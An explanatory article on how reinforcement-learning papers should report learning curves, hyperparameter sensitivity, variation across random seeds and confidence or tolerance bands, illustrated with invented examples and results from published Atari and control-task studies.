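# Reporting learning curves and performance regions in reinforcement-learning papers

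## What learning curves and performance regions show that a single score does not

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts on an environment, such as a video game, a maze, or a simulated robot. At each environment step, the agent takes one action, and the environment responds with a new situation and a number called the reward. Many tasks are divided into episodes, such as one play of a game from start to finish. The return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode, and training aims to make it as large as possible.

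Researchers often discount the return, so that a reward counts for less the later it comes. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) uses a small maze where the only reward is 1 at the goal, and every step of delay multiplies that reward by 0.99. An agent that reaches the goal in 15 steps gets a return of about 0.86, while one that takes 200 steps gets about 0.13.

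The agent produces its own training data by acting, and its actions depend on what it has learned so far, so a lucky start can change the course of training. A run is one complete training of one agent from scratch. Two runs of the same program usually differ because chance affects the neural network's starting weights, the agent's exploratory actions and often the environment. The random seed is the number that fixes these chance elements, and researchers repeat an experiment with different seeds to get independent runs.

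Somebody also has to choose the hyperparameters before training starts. One of them, the step size, controls how far each update moves the agent's estimates. A parameter setting gives a value to every hyperparameter, and an algorithm with one parameter setting is a fully specified algorithm. Patterson and colleagues compare an algorithm to a species of rat, a fully specified algorithm to a subspecies, and an agent to one rat in a maze. In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) count 16 hyperparameters in DQN, the deep Q-network that made neural networks the usual approach to Atari games, and 25 in its successor Rainbow, not including the design of the network.

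A paper can reduce its results to one number per algorithm, typically the average return at the end of training. It can also show a learning curve, which plots performance against the amount of experience, and report how performance changed with the parameter setting. Which of these results the paper reports can determine which algorithm looks better.

### Two invented algorithms

Suppose algorithms A and B learn the same game, which has a maximum score of 100, and a researcher measures both at five equally spaced times during training.

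| Share of training completed | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 60 | 80 | 85 | 88 | 90 | 80.6 |
| Algorithm B | 10 | 20 | 40 | 75 | 95 | 48 |

B has the higher final score, 95 to 90. But A has a much higher average over training, which is proportional to the area under the learning curve. Its five scores add up to 403, compared with 240 for B. A reader who sees only one of these comparisons will get the wrong idea about the other.

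The rows also show how the scores changed during training, which neither summary does. In the last fifth of training, A gained 2 points and had nearly levelled off, while B gained 20 and was still climbing. A researcher who had stopped at 80% of training would have reported a clear win for A, 88 to 75. The table doesn't show whether B would have moved further ahead or collapsed with longer training.

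All these scores come from one step size. The researcher then trains both algorithms at a smaller and a larger step size and records the final scores.

| Step size | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 85 | 90 | 84 |
| Algorithm B | 30 | 95 | 20 |

B beats A only at the medium step size. It loses by 55 points at the small one and by 64 at the large one. Someone who picked one of the three at random could expect a score of about 86 from A and 48 from B. Three step sizes are too few to show how wide a range B does well in. B might score near 95 only in a narrow range around the medium step size, or across almost the whole range between the small and large ones.

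### What the score leaves out

A single score hides variation across training time, repeated runs, parameter settings and tasks. Published experiments have found reversals across each of these about as sharp as those in the invented examples.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) plots learning curves on the Atari game Centipede for DQN and for Sarsa(λ), an older method run with hand-designed features. Sarsa(λ) reached a high score early, then became unstable and lost it. DQN's best score was much lower, but its performance was steadier. A table of best scores would show Sarsa(λ)'s peak and omit the fall. Averaging over training helps little, because Sarsa(λ) still comes out well ahead.

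Algorithms can also be at different stages of learning when they are scored. *SoK* (2026), a study of pitfalls in reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, tests PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm) with its default setting and with three variants that each changed one hyperparameter. By 2.5 million steps, the default and the variant with altered clipping had levelled off, while the variants that changed the learning rate or the discount factor were still improving. A ranking at that point would compare configurations that had finished learning with others that had not, and only the learning curves show this.

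A single score also hides how much results vary between repeated runs. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 independent DQN agents on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, and recorded each agent's performance after 100,000 steps. The mean was about −425. The most common result was about −450, while some agents reached about −250. If every agent had scored one of those two values, a mean of −425 would imply that one in eight scored −250 and none scored the mean. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore treats performance under each parameter setting as a distribution and each new seed as a sample from it. The mean that papers usually report summarizes a few such samples.

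Suppose algorithm A averages 90 over five training runs and algorithm B averages 95. B's runs might have scored 99, 99, 99, 99 and 79, while A's all landed within a point of 90. Anyone who planned to train once and use the result would have to weigh a likely gain of about 9 points from choosing B against a one-in-five chance of losing about 11.

Hyperparameter settings matter at least as much. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) reports hyperparameter sweeps for several algorithms and environments. The worst value of a hyperparameter performed within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases, and median performance dropped by less than 20% in only 13. The first count compares only the extremes, but together the two counts show that a score obtained at one setting is not a reliable estimate of performance at others.

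A hyperparameter setting that works well on one task does not reliably work well on another. Adkins and colleagues ran PPO at 625 settings on two simulated locomotion tasks, Halfcheetah and Swimmer. One setting scored near the top in Halfcheetah but did poorly in Swimmer, while another was in the top quarter in both. If a paper tuned PPO separately for each task and reported only the two high scores, readers could not tell whether any single setting would have achieved both.

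An average over tasks can hide how methods compare on individual tasks. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) tested five versions of one learning method on 55 Atari games. The versions differed in how they turned the screen or the console's memory into inputs. The paper rescaled the scores to make games comparable, then averaged them. A version named LSH looked far better than the others on this average, entirely because of one game, Zaxxon. But a version named BASS did significantly better than LSH on 36 games and significantly worse on 17.

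The choice of games can change how algorithms rank, just as the choice of average can. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) compared DQN with Rainbow on several subsets of the Atari games, using five seeds per game, and the ranking of the two algorithms changed dramatically with the subset. Castro concludes that researchers should rely less on aggregate scores and analyse games one by one. This makes papers longer and more tedious to read, but it is hard to see how a reader could otherwise learn that an average depends on one game.

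### Which reader needs which view

An engineer training a physical robot cares about the early part of the learning curve, because each step takes time and wears out parts. If the engineer can run only one fifth of the training in the example, A scores 60 and B scores 10, and B's eventual 95 is of no use. For this engineer, the average score over training is a fair single-number substitute for the curve, provided that the horizontal axis counts steps. Patterson and colleagues warn against counting episodes, because one agent may spend 9,999 steps exploring in its first episode while another finds the goal in 100. On a plot against episodes, the first agent then appears to learn much faster, although it has used far more experience.

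For other readers who want the best final agent and have a fast simulator and time to tune, B at the medium step size is the right choice. They also need to see the end of the curve, because B was still improving when training stopped, and the spread between runs if they intend to train only a few times.

Other people cannot tune, because every trial is expensive or the task will change after deployment. The second table matters most to them, and A is the obvious choice because its worst final score is 84, against 20 for B. Papers are not much help to this group. Jordan, Cohen and Thomas point out that published results commonly come only from well-tuned models and so give an optimistic picture. They propose showing tuned performance together with how hard the tuning is, which they measure from the distribution of results across many settings.

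Patterson and colleagues similarly distinguish experiments that study how an algorithm behaves across its settings from those that look for its best possible performance and those that simulate a deployment. They consider deployment the hardest to study because reinforcement learning has no general counterpart to cross-validation, the standard way of choosing hyperparameters on held-out data in other kinds of machine learning. A table with one tuned score per algorithm shows best possible performance, but readers often take it to show how the algorithms would perform in deployment.

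### Regions, landscapes and bands

"Performance region" has no standard definition, but a workable one is the set of parameter settings at which an algorithm reaches a stated level of performance. In the example, at a level of 80 points, A's region contains all three step sizes and B's contains only the medium one. At 92 points, A's region is empty, while B's still contains the medium step size. A claim that one algorithm has the larger region therefore means little unless the author states the level and the range of settings tried.

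Most papers use other terms for performance regions. A sensitivity curve plots performance against the values of one hyperparameter. A hyperparameter landscape does the same for several hyperparameters at once, with performance as the height of a surface. Adkins and colleagues observe that the field has no agreed standard for describing performance across hyperparameters. Their paper uses "region" differently, for the areas of a chart that plots each algorithm's tuned score against how much that score depends on tuning hyperparameters separately for each environment.

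The shaded band around a learning curve comes from repeated runs, nearly always at a single parameter setting. Its meaning depends on the statistic used, such as a confidence interval for the mean or a range that should contain most runs. B could therefore have a thin band at the medium step size and still score 20 at the large one.

### From textbook experiments to tables of scores

Learning curves and performance across parameter settings used to be easier to report. Patterson and colleagues recount that before DQN appeared, the field was small, and a large experiment might have involved half a dozen state variables and thousands of episodes. Researchers commonly began by repeating experiments from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook and then built on them. In one of the book's early examples, an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options with unknown average payoffs. Sutton and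 Barto plot learning curves over 1,000 steps, averaged over 2,000 runs. A few pages later, they plot each method's average reward over those steps against the value of its own parameter, varied by factors of two. This second plot shows the effect of the parameter but not the course of learning, which readers can see in the earlier curves.

The Arcade Learning Environment made dozens of Atari 2600 games available through one interface, which allowed evaluation on a larger scale. Bellemare and colleagues tuned their methods on 5 games and tested them on 50 others. In each trial, an agent trained for 5,000 episodes and then played 500 more without learning. The paper reports the average score over those 500 episodes, across 30 trials. This gives one number per method and game, which does not show how the agent performed during the 5,000 training episodes. The design's main merit was that the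 test games played no part in the tuning. The paper noted that a large table of scores does not make comparison easy.

Machado and colleagues observe that researchers with a few tasks usually plot learning curves, but that 60 curves are hard to display and harder to compare. Authors turned to summary numbers largely because of this, and different authors chose different ones. The DQN paper reported the score of the best policy found during training, and many later papers did the same.

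Machado and colleagues proposed a compromise in which papers report the average score over the last 100 training episodes at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames, and publish the full curves as data. Even four points can show whether an agent is still improving. In their results for Sarsa(λ), the score in Asterix rises from 2,088 to 3,411, 3,768 and 4,395, so learning was still under way at the end. In Freeway it rises from 28.7 to 31.8 by 50 million frames and does not improve over the remaining three quarters of training.

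According to Castro, the community still mostly ranks algorithms by a single final score, which is normalized against a human player's score and aggregated over games and seeds. Using separate games for tuning and testing, as the first Atari experiments did, has become less common.

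## Recording and drawing the curve of one run

To produce a learning curve, the experimenter's program logs the total number of environment steps the agent has taken and the episode's return each time an episode ends. The experimenter then makes several choices about how to plot the log, and some of them can change which of two agents seems to learn faster.

### Steps, episodes and frames

The horizontal axis can count episodes or steps. In an example from Patterson and colleagues, one agent spends 9,999 steps on its first episode building a model of its environment, and it may be close to optimal by its second. The other agent, at 100 steps per episode, would be finishing its 100th episode when the first agent finishes its first. A plot against steps lines up these two moments, and most of the difference seen in a plot against episodes may vanish.

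Training every agent for the same number of episodes gives some agents more training than others. In a maze, good agents finish quickly, so they get less training than bad ones. In many Atari games, good agents survive longer, so they get more. Machado and colleagues point out that the first Atari benchmark, which fixed the number of episodes, may have magnified the lead of agents that learned early. Fixing the number of steps instead gives every agent the same amount of training and keeps the running time predictable.

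On Atari, a "step" can mean either an action or a frame. Agents usually choose an action once every four frames, and the emulator repeats it until the next choice. The usual training length since DQN is 200 million frames, which is 50 million actions or about 38 days of continuous play. The newer Atari 100K benchmark, which uses 26 games to test how well agents learn from little data, counts actions. Its 100,000 actions are 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) call this naming frustratingly confusing in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, and a footnote in that paper wrongly converts 200 million frames to 500,000 actions. Machado and colleagues recommend including skipped frames in the count, because the designer chooses how often an agent acts.

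### Return while learning, or in test episodes

The vertical axis can show the online return, which is the return of ordinary training episodes, including exploratory actions. It can also show the offline return, which researchers measure by pausing learning at intervals and letting the agent play separate test episodes. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017), for instance, froze learning after every million training frames and evaluated the agent for 500,000 more. Over 200 million training frames, this adds 100 million evaluation frames, which do not count towards the training length.

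Online return can understate what an agent has learned. If the agent acts at random one time in five, its curve shows how well it does with those random actions, and readers can't tell how well it would do without them. Test episodes leave out the reward lost to exploring. Machado and colleagues describe an agent that explores and performs badly throughout training, then switches to the best actions it knows for the test. Its test score would be high, though a robot that behaved this way would have been useless throughout training.

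An offline curve suits an agent that will be trained in a simulator, frozen and deployed, and online return suits one that has to work while it learns. Patterson and colleagues list drawing conclusions about online performance from offline results as a common error. The two kinds of curve look alike, so the caption has to identify which one is plotted. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports both for Atari: the average over training episodes in each million frames, and a 125,000-step test of each run's last checkpoint.

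The author also has to say whether the plotted return is discounted. Many agents discount internally, even on tasks whose score has no discount. Patterson and colleagues treat that discount as another hyperparameter and would plot the undiscounted return. Castro asks authors to state the discounts used in training and in evaluation, and to use the same evaluation discount for all the algorithms they compare. Some tasks do need a discounted return. For example, if the only reward is 1 at the goal, the undiscounted return is 1 whether the agent takes 10 steps or 10,000, so the curve cannot show any improvement in speed.

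### How often to record, and what smoothing does

Logging every episode is safest, because a reader can average a full log but cannot recover detail from an averaged one. The plot usually needs some averaging, but too wide an average can make a complete collapse look like a small dip. Suppose an agent earns 80 in every episode except for ten in a row, in which it earns 0. A running average over 10 episodes drops to 0, while one over 100 episodes never falls below 72.

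Averaging also changes when improvements appear on the curve. If an agent's return jumps from 0 to 100 at step 500,000, an average over the previous 100,000 steps reaches 50 at step 550,000 and 100 only at step 600,000. An average over a window of the same width centred on each point starts to rise at step 450,000, before the agent has improved.

Binning divides training into equal stretches and plots one average for each, which can be taken over episodes or over steps. In the maze with the 0.99 discount, a bin of 10,000 steps might contain one episode of 9,000 steps, with a return of practically zero, and ten episodes of 100 steps, each with a return of about 0.37. The average over the 11 episodes is 0.33. The average over the 10,000 steps is 0.037, because the agent spent nine tenths of its time in the long episode. Either average is defensible, but readers can't tell which one a paper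 used if it reports only "average return".

### One run in the maze

Patterson and colleagues work through the curve of a single agent in this maze. The agent uses Expected Sarsa, which estimates the return of each action in each position. After every step, the agent corrects its estimate for the action it just took, using the average of its estimates for the next position, weighted by how likely it is to choose each action there. The agent acts at random with probability 0.2 and trains for 30,000 steps.

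The curve's height at each step is the return of the episode that step belongs to. An episode of 50 steps has a return of about 0.6, so it appears as a horizontal segment 50 steps wide at a height of about 0.6. The program can draw the segment only after the episode has ended. The whole run looks like a staircase with treads of unequal width.

The first flat segment lies just below 0.2, a return that corresponds to about 160 steps, so the agent happened on the goal early. The curve then drops to about zero and stays there for one very long episode. The agent did reach the goal at the end of that episode, but after 500 steps the goal is worth only 0.007, and after 1,000 steps 0.00004, which is too small to tell from zero on a plot. Near the end of training, the agent reliably reaches the goal in 15 to 17 steps, for a return between 0.86 and 0.84, and the shortest route takes 15 steps.

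The average height of the curve over all the steps, which Patterson and colleagues call the return rate, is 0.827. A run that stayed at zero for 800 steps and at 0.85 for the other 29,200 would have the same average, which suggests that the agent lost about 800 steps' worth of good performance while learning. This is only a rough guide, because the actual run also had some other low stretches. An average over episodes would barely show the loss. At 16 steps per good episode, the simplified run would have about 1,800 good episodes and one long bad one, and their average would be 0.85.

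The experimenter needs a rule for the last episode, since a run of exactly 30,000 steps will probably stop in the middle of one. If the program discards unfinished episodes and the agent gets stuck for the last third of training, the curve ends on the agent's last success and doesn't show that it got stuck. Machado and colleagues prefer to let the agent finish the episode in which it passes the step limit, which typically adds negligible experience.

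### How long to train

A curve describes early learning if it is still rising when training stops, and final performance if it has been flat for many steps. A much longer run can show whether the agent stays at that level. Patterson and colleagues suggest running the agent for longer than planned to see whether it levels off, then reporting a shorter stretch if early learning is the subject. A flat curve does not prove that the agent has found a good solution. The maze agent's curve was flat at zero, and scores in Atari's Montezuma's Revenge stagnate because rewards are very rare and agents cannot find more of them.

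Which algorithm scores higher can depend on how long they are trained. In Machado and colleagues' results for Beam Rider, Sarsa(λ) leads DQN by 1,149 to 694 at 10 million frames, but DQN leads by 4,552 to 1,851 at 50 million. DQN led in fewer than 20% of all 60 games at 10 million frames, and the two were about level at 100 million.

More recent algorithms also change rank, over a much wider range of training lengths. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, ran seven of them on the 100K benchmark. *Non-decreasing Quantile Function Network with Efficient Exploration for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists published scores for five of the seven after full-length training. The scores below are medians over games, scaled so that 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester. DQN learns only the average return, while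 C51, QR-DQN and IQN learn the whole distribution of possible returns, each describing it more flexibly than the one before.

| Algorithm | 100,000 steps, 26 games | Full-length training, 55 games |
|---|---|---|
| C51 | 9.4% | 178% |
| DQN with prioritised replay | 8.4% | 124% |
| QR-DQN | 8.2% | 193% |
| IQN | 5.3% | 218% |
| DQN | 4.8% | 79% |

C51, QR-DQN and IQN finish in the opposite order on both the mean and the median. The columns cover different games and evaluation methods, so only the orderings are comparable. DQN comes last in both columns.

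Korkmaz's main example is the dueling network, a 2016 design that separately estimates how good a situation is and how much each action adds. Its median at 100,000 steps was 23%, more than twice that of C51, though C51 and Double DQN, another early variant, had slightly higher means. Korkmaz argues that researchers left the dueling network out of comparisons on the 100K benchmark because they assumed the best algorithm at 200 million frames would also be best at 100,000 steps. DrQ, which adds image augmentation to a dueling network, had reported an 82% gain over a version of Rainbow. Korkmaz puts its gain over the plain dueling network at 11%.

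Korkmaz also offers a theoretical reason for such reversals, based on a known bound on regret, the total return an agent loses compared with the best policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret after K episodes is d√K + √d·I·K, where d is the number of features the agent uses and I measures how badly those features fit the problem. By this formula, a small model with d = 10 and I = 0.1 has a regret of about 4,200 after 10,000 episodes, while a large one with d = 100 and I = 0.001 has 10,100. After a million episodes, the small model's regret is about 326,000 and the large one's is 110,000. The small model learns quickly but keeps making errors, which eventually add up to more regret than the large model's slow start. The theorem covers linear models on specially constructed problems, so it shows that reversals can happen but doesn't explain why IQN trails at 100,000 steps.

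Tuning could be part of the explanation. When the 100K benchmark appeared, its creators reported that their method, SimPLe, beat Rainbow. Another group then retuned Rainbow for short runs, and it beat SimPLe. Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested how general this problem is in about 108,000 training runs, varying 12 hyperparameters of two agents designed for the 100K benchmark. The best settings at 100,000 steps mostly did not carry over to 40 million frames. Even the best values of Adam's epsilon, a small constant mainly used to prevent numerical errors, switched order between the two lengths. Korkmaz gave the baselines DrQ's settings on the short benchmark, so the table shows that rank changes with run length for algorithms with particular settings, but not whether IQN tuned for 100,000 steps would still trail C51.

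Castro concludes that the research question must determine the length of an experiment, and that authors should state the connection. Papers use lengths such as 100,000 steps and 4, 40, 100 and 200 million frames. Castro thinks that computing budgets explain most of these choices and that some are arbitrary. Castro cites BBF as a good example, because its developers built the agent for the 100K benchmark but trained it for longer to check that it kept improving. The right length will probably also vary between games.

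Without a common training length, papers are hard to compare and budgets can grow without limit. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) describes training budgets rising to 10 billion and then 100 billion frames, and urges researchers to stay within 200 million. Researchers can still choose a total length that suits their question if they also report results at standard points along the way.

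### When to cut an episode off

Some agents never reach the end of an episode, so experimenters often set a cutoff, a maximum number of steps after which the program returns the agent to the start. In Mountain Car, where each step gives a reward of −1, early implementations had no cutoff, and a typical agent needed a few thousand steps to finish its first episode. A later, widely used version stops each episode at 200 steps.

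Patterson and colleagues ran EQRC, an algorithm that uses a neural network, on Mountain Car with cutoffs of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. Shorter cutoffs made performance look much better and much less variable. Part of the effect comes simply from cutting long episodes short. Suppose five episodes would last 150, 180, 400, 3,000 and 9,000 steps without a cutoff. The average return is −2,546 with a cutoff of 10,000, −346 with 500 and −186 with 200. At 200, the three longest episodes also get the same return. The cutoff changes the task as well, because it gives a stuck agent a fresh start. Patterson and colleagues recommend a cutoff of at least 10,000 steps for Mountain Car. An experiment with a fixed number of steps does not need a cutoff to finish on time, but a long one prevents a single bad episode from taking up the whole run.

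The learning rule must also treat a cutoff differently from the goal. Reaching the goal in Mountain Car ends the penalties, so the agent should learn that states near it are valuable. If the program treats a cutoff the same way, the agent learns that the places where it got stuck are valuable too. When Patterson and colleagues repeated a published comparison, they suspected a bug of this kind in the code for Half-Cheetah, a simulated robot. The baseline algorithm's curve differed between the two versions of the environment code they tried.

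A related problem arises in Atari games that give the player several lives. Ending the training episode at each lost life may teach the agent to avoid dying, but it can also hurt performance. Machado and colleagues recommend ending episodes only when the game is over. Castro reports that the choice between the two can greatly affect DQN's results, and that popular software libraries use different defaults.

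### The Atari protocol and its use today

Machado and colleagues' protocol specifies most of these choices for Atari. It takes scores from training episodes at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames, with no separate test phase. With probability 0.25, the emulator also repeats the agent's previous action instead of executing the new one. Without these repeats, the games are deterministic, and an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of button presses. One algorithm built to do this scored 6,909 in Asterix without the repeats and 308 with them.

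Machado and colleagues meant it to replace the reporting of the best policy, which hides collapses like the one in Centipede. Reporting the best policy also ignores the reward lost while exploring and tends to overestimate performance, since the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. In Asterix, DQN's average score over five runs fell from 3,423 at 100 million frames to 2,867 at 200 million, while the standard deviation between runs grew from 214 to 1,355. Five runs are too few to establish that the decline is real, but reporting only the best policy would have hidden the possible decline.

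Reporting several points also helps researchers with less computing power, who can stop at 50 million frames and still compare their results with published ones. Averaging each score over 100 episodes is less satisfactory. If an agent survives for half an hour per game, 100 episodes take 10.8 million frames, which is more than all the training before the first reporting point. If each game lasts two minutes, 100 episodes take only 720,000 frames. The protocol therefore smooths some games much more heavily than others, which is one reason the full curves are useful.

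Current papers partly follow the protocol. They normally count frames or steps, but the four reporting points fit the 100K benchmark badly because the first comes after 25 times as much training as the whole benchmark allows. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) plots Atari learning curves up to 10 million frames, the protocol's first point. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) tabulates average scores for each game at 100,000 steps, over five runs. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) tabulates aggregate scores at the same point. Korkmaz comes closer to the protocol's purpose, with learning curves for 15 games at 100,000 steps and aggregate curves at both lengths. Authors who use the short benchmark could keep the protocol's proportions by reporting scores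 at 5,000, 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 steps, without extra training.

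## Showing how much repeated runs differ

The curve of one run describes only one agent, and repeated runs of the same algorithm can differ widely. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* by training TRPO (trust region policy optimisation, an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the agent's behaviour) ten times on the simulated robot HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average curves were far enough apart to look like the results of two different algorithms, and a t-test, which tests whether chance could explain the gap between two averages, gave p = 0.0016.

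The experiment shows that such a gap can occur, but not how often. Ten runs can be split into two equal groups in 126 ways, and a large gap in one split means less if most of the others show little difference. The reported p-value also averages over all of training, where neighbouring points on a curve are far from independent.

Henderson and colleagues tested TRPO, PPO, DDPG and ACKTR. Their widest comparison covered four environments, and they varied network size, reward scaling and the codebase as well as the seed. Later summaries sometimes get this wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists the algorithms as PPO, TRPO, DDPG, TD3 and SAC, although TD3 and SAC did not appear until 2018, and describes six environments with only the seed varied.

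Changing only the random seed can make learning curves differ widely. *GzDRL* (2026) trained PPO on a hovering task in a simulator whose physics repeats exactly. The curves from five runs with the same seed coincided, while those from five runs with different seeds spread widely. In a setup like this, repeating a seed adds no information, so the five same-seed runs count as one.

### What each band measures

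Most papers summarise repeated runs with a mean curve and a shaded band. Suppose n runs give results M₁ to Mₙ with mean M̄, where each result is either a run's summary number or the height of its curve at one step. Papers commonly use one of six bands.

| Band | How to compute it | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | M̄ ± s, where s² = Σ(Mᵢ − M̄)² / (n − 1) | How far single runs typically lie from the mean |
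| Standard error | M̄ ± s/√n | How far the mean of n runs typically lies from the true mean |
| Confidence interval, Student's t | M̄ ± t·s/√n | Where the true mean lies, if results roughly follow a bell curve |
| Confidence interval, bootstrap | 2.5th to 97.5th percentile of resampled means | Where the true mean lies, without assuming a bell curve |
| Percentile range | 5th to 95th percentile of the runs | Where the middle 90% of runs lie |
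| Tolerance interval | Percentile range, widened to allow for the number of runs | A range that contains, say, 90% of all possible runs, with 95% confidence |

The standard error and both confidence intervals describe uncertainty about the mean, and they shrink towards zero as runs are added. The other three describe how much the runs themselves differ, so as runs are added they become more accurate and settle at a fixed width.

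The multiplier t corrects for having to estimate the spread from the same few runs. For a 95% interval, t is 4.303 with three runs, 2.262 with ten, and 1.962 with a thousand. The 95% means that if many researchers repeated the experiment and each computed the interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true mean.

The bootstrap computes an interval by resampling the observed results instead of assuming a bell curve. The program randomly draws n results from the n observed ones, allowing repeats, and records their mean. It does this perhaps 10,000 times and reports the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the means as the ends of the interval. The interval can never extend beyond the lowest and highest observed results.

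### A worked case

Suppose the runs have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The table gives the distance from the mean to the edge of each band.

| Runs | Standard deviation | Standard error | 95% confidence interval | Tolerance interval (90% of runs, 95% confidence, assuming a bell curve) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 11.5 | 49.7 | 168 |
| 10 | 20 | 6.3 | 14.3 | 57 |
| 30 | 20 | 3.7 | 7.5 | 43 |

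With three runs, a paper could draw a standard-error band of ±11.5 or a 95% confidence interval of ±50 from the same data, and both would be correct if labelled. The true mean might be anywhere from about 50 to 150, which the narrower band doesn't show. With 30 runs, the confidence interval narrows to ±7.5, but 90% of individual runs still fall within about ±33 of the mean. Someone who plans to train only once needs the ±33 figure. A tolerance interval is wider than that when there are few runs, and shrinks toward it as runs are added.

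Readers sometimes treat a standard-error band as a loose confidence interval. If results are normally distributed across runs, the t-distribution implies that the band contains the true mean about 58% of the time with three runs and 66% with ten, not the 50% that Patterson and colleagues give for ten. Two non-overlapping bands from three runs each are therefore weak evidence of a difference.

Scores may also not follow a bell curve. The five runs of algorithm B from the first section scored 99, 99, 99, 99 and 79. Student's formula gives an interval from 84 to 106, although the game's maximum score is 100. The bootstrap gives 87 to 99, which is within the possible range. But if each run has a one-in-five chance of going wrong, about a third of five-run experiments will contain no bad run. All five scores will then be 99, and both intervals will have zero width.

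A tolerance interval can also be built without assuming a bell curve. The simplest version extends from the lowest result to the highest. It contains less than 90% of all possible runs with probability 0.9ⁿ + n × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, the chance that at most one of n runs lands in a given tenth of the population. This is 5.2% with 45 runs and 4.8% with 46, so a distribution-free tolerance interval for 90% of runs with 95% confidence needs at least 46 runs. With ten runs, the interval contains 90% of the population with only 26% confidence. An interval for 70% of runs with 95% confidence needs at least 14.

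With 46 to 60 runs, no run can be left out, so the interval is the full range. Patterson and colleagues plot such intervals for 50 DQN agents on Mountain Car. For larger samples, they use the binomial distribution to find how many runs can safely be left outside the interval, then split that number evenly between the top and the bottom.

### Failures that ten runs miss

Patterson and colleagues trained DQN agents on PuddleWorld, a navigation task with puddles that carry a penalty. Most agents did well, but about 5% performed very badly. The chance that ten runs include no failures is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In that case, an experimenter would overestimate the average and underestimate the spread, and could not detect the error from the plot.

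In their example, ten runs happened to miss every failure. Four of the confidence intervals they computed did not include the average they had established from 250 runs. The more cautious sample Bernstein interval did, because it assumes very little about the results and is very wide. But telling DQN from a rival algorithm took as many as 1,000 runs with the Bernstein interval, compared with 30 with the bootstrap.

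Patterson and colleagues found that about 20 runs were enough to show the variation in this case, and 30 were enough to estimate the mean. But if 5% of runs fail, a set of 20 will contain no failures 36% of the time, and a set of 30 will contain none 21% of the time. It takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

Patterson and colleagues saw rare catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tried, not just PuddleWorld. In Lunar Lander, some agents flew off and collected huge penalties until the cutoff ended the episode. In Cliff World, some agents got permanently stuck in a corner, and a few learned to jump off the cliff immediately. The interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the scores, would leave out these agents.

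### A hundred runs on each of 59 tasks

In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) measured how common such irregular results are. They trained PPO and SAC (soft actor-critic, which also rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied) on 59 simulated control tasks, with 100 seeds per task. PPO trained for 10 million steps and SAC for 1 million. They measured each run's performance as its average return over all training episodes, including exploration.

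The results usually did not follow a bell curve. Some distributions were roughly normal, some had one peak and a long tail, and some had two peaks. The Shapiro-Wilk test, which checks whether data could plausibly come from a normal distribution, found significant evidence against normality in about 68% of cases. With 100 runs, the test can detect fairly mild departures, so these cases were not all as far from normal as PuddleWorld.

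On pendulum-swingup, in which the agent has to swing a pendulum upright, about 30% of PPO runs failed and scored near zero, but the band of one standard deviation around the mean did not include them. In a simplified example where 70 runs score 800 and 30 score 0, the mean is 560, far from any run's score, and the standard deviation is about 370. The band therefore runs from roughly 190 to 930, which excludes every failed run and extends above the highest score.

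Tanaka and Mahmood propose a percentile measure instead, the min-max normalised inter-percentile range. For a task T and a central share of X% of the runs, it is

(U₅₀₊X/₂ − U₅₀₋X/₂) / (Max_T − Min_T),

where U with a subscript is that percentile of the runs' performances, and Max_T and Min_T are the highest and lowest possible scores on the task. They recommend X = 90, which uses the 95th and 5th percentiles, and call the result min-max IPR-90. If the 5th percentile is 300 and the 95th is 800 on a task scored from 0 to 1,000, the measure is 50%.

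Dividing by the task's range makes tasks comparable when the limits of that range are known, as they are for 48 of the 59 tasks. For the other 11, which come from the MuJoCo set of simulated robots, the two researchers used the lowest and highest returns in their own experiments. One extreme run can therefore change the measure for every algorithm on that task, and the figures would not be directly comparable with another laboratory's.

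They applied the measure to four algorithms on the 48 tasks and to two more on five Atari games, again with 100 runs each. TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2 learn a model of the environment and use it to plan. The figures below are percentages of each task's score range, averaged over tasks, and cover all of training.

| Algorithm | Tasks | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Min-max IPR-90 |
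|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 48 control tasks | 20.6 | 28.9 | 35.1 | 29.3 |
| SAC | 48 control tasks | 22.2 | 26.4 | 32.6 | 19.9 |
| TD-MPC | 48 control tasks | 33.7 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 12.0 |
| TD-MPC2 | 48 control tasks | 32.6 | 40.7 | 44.8 | 18.2 |
| DQN | 5 Atari games | 11.1 | 23.2 | 28.4 | 17.4 |
| Rainbow | 5 Atari games | 48.8 | 56.7 | 63.2 | 14.3 |

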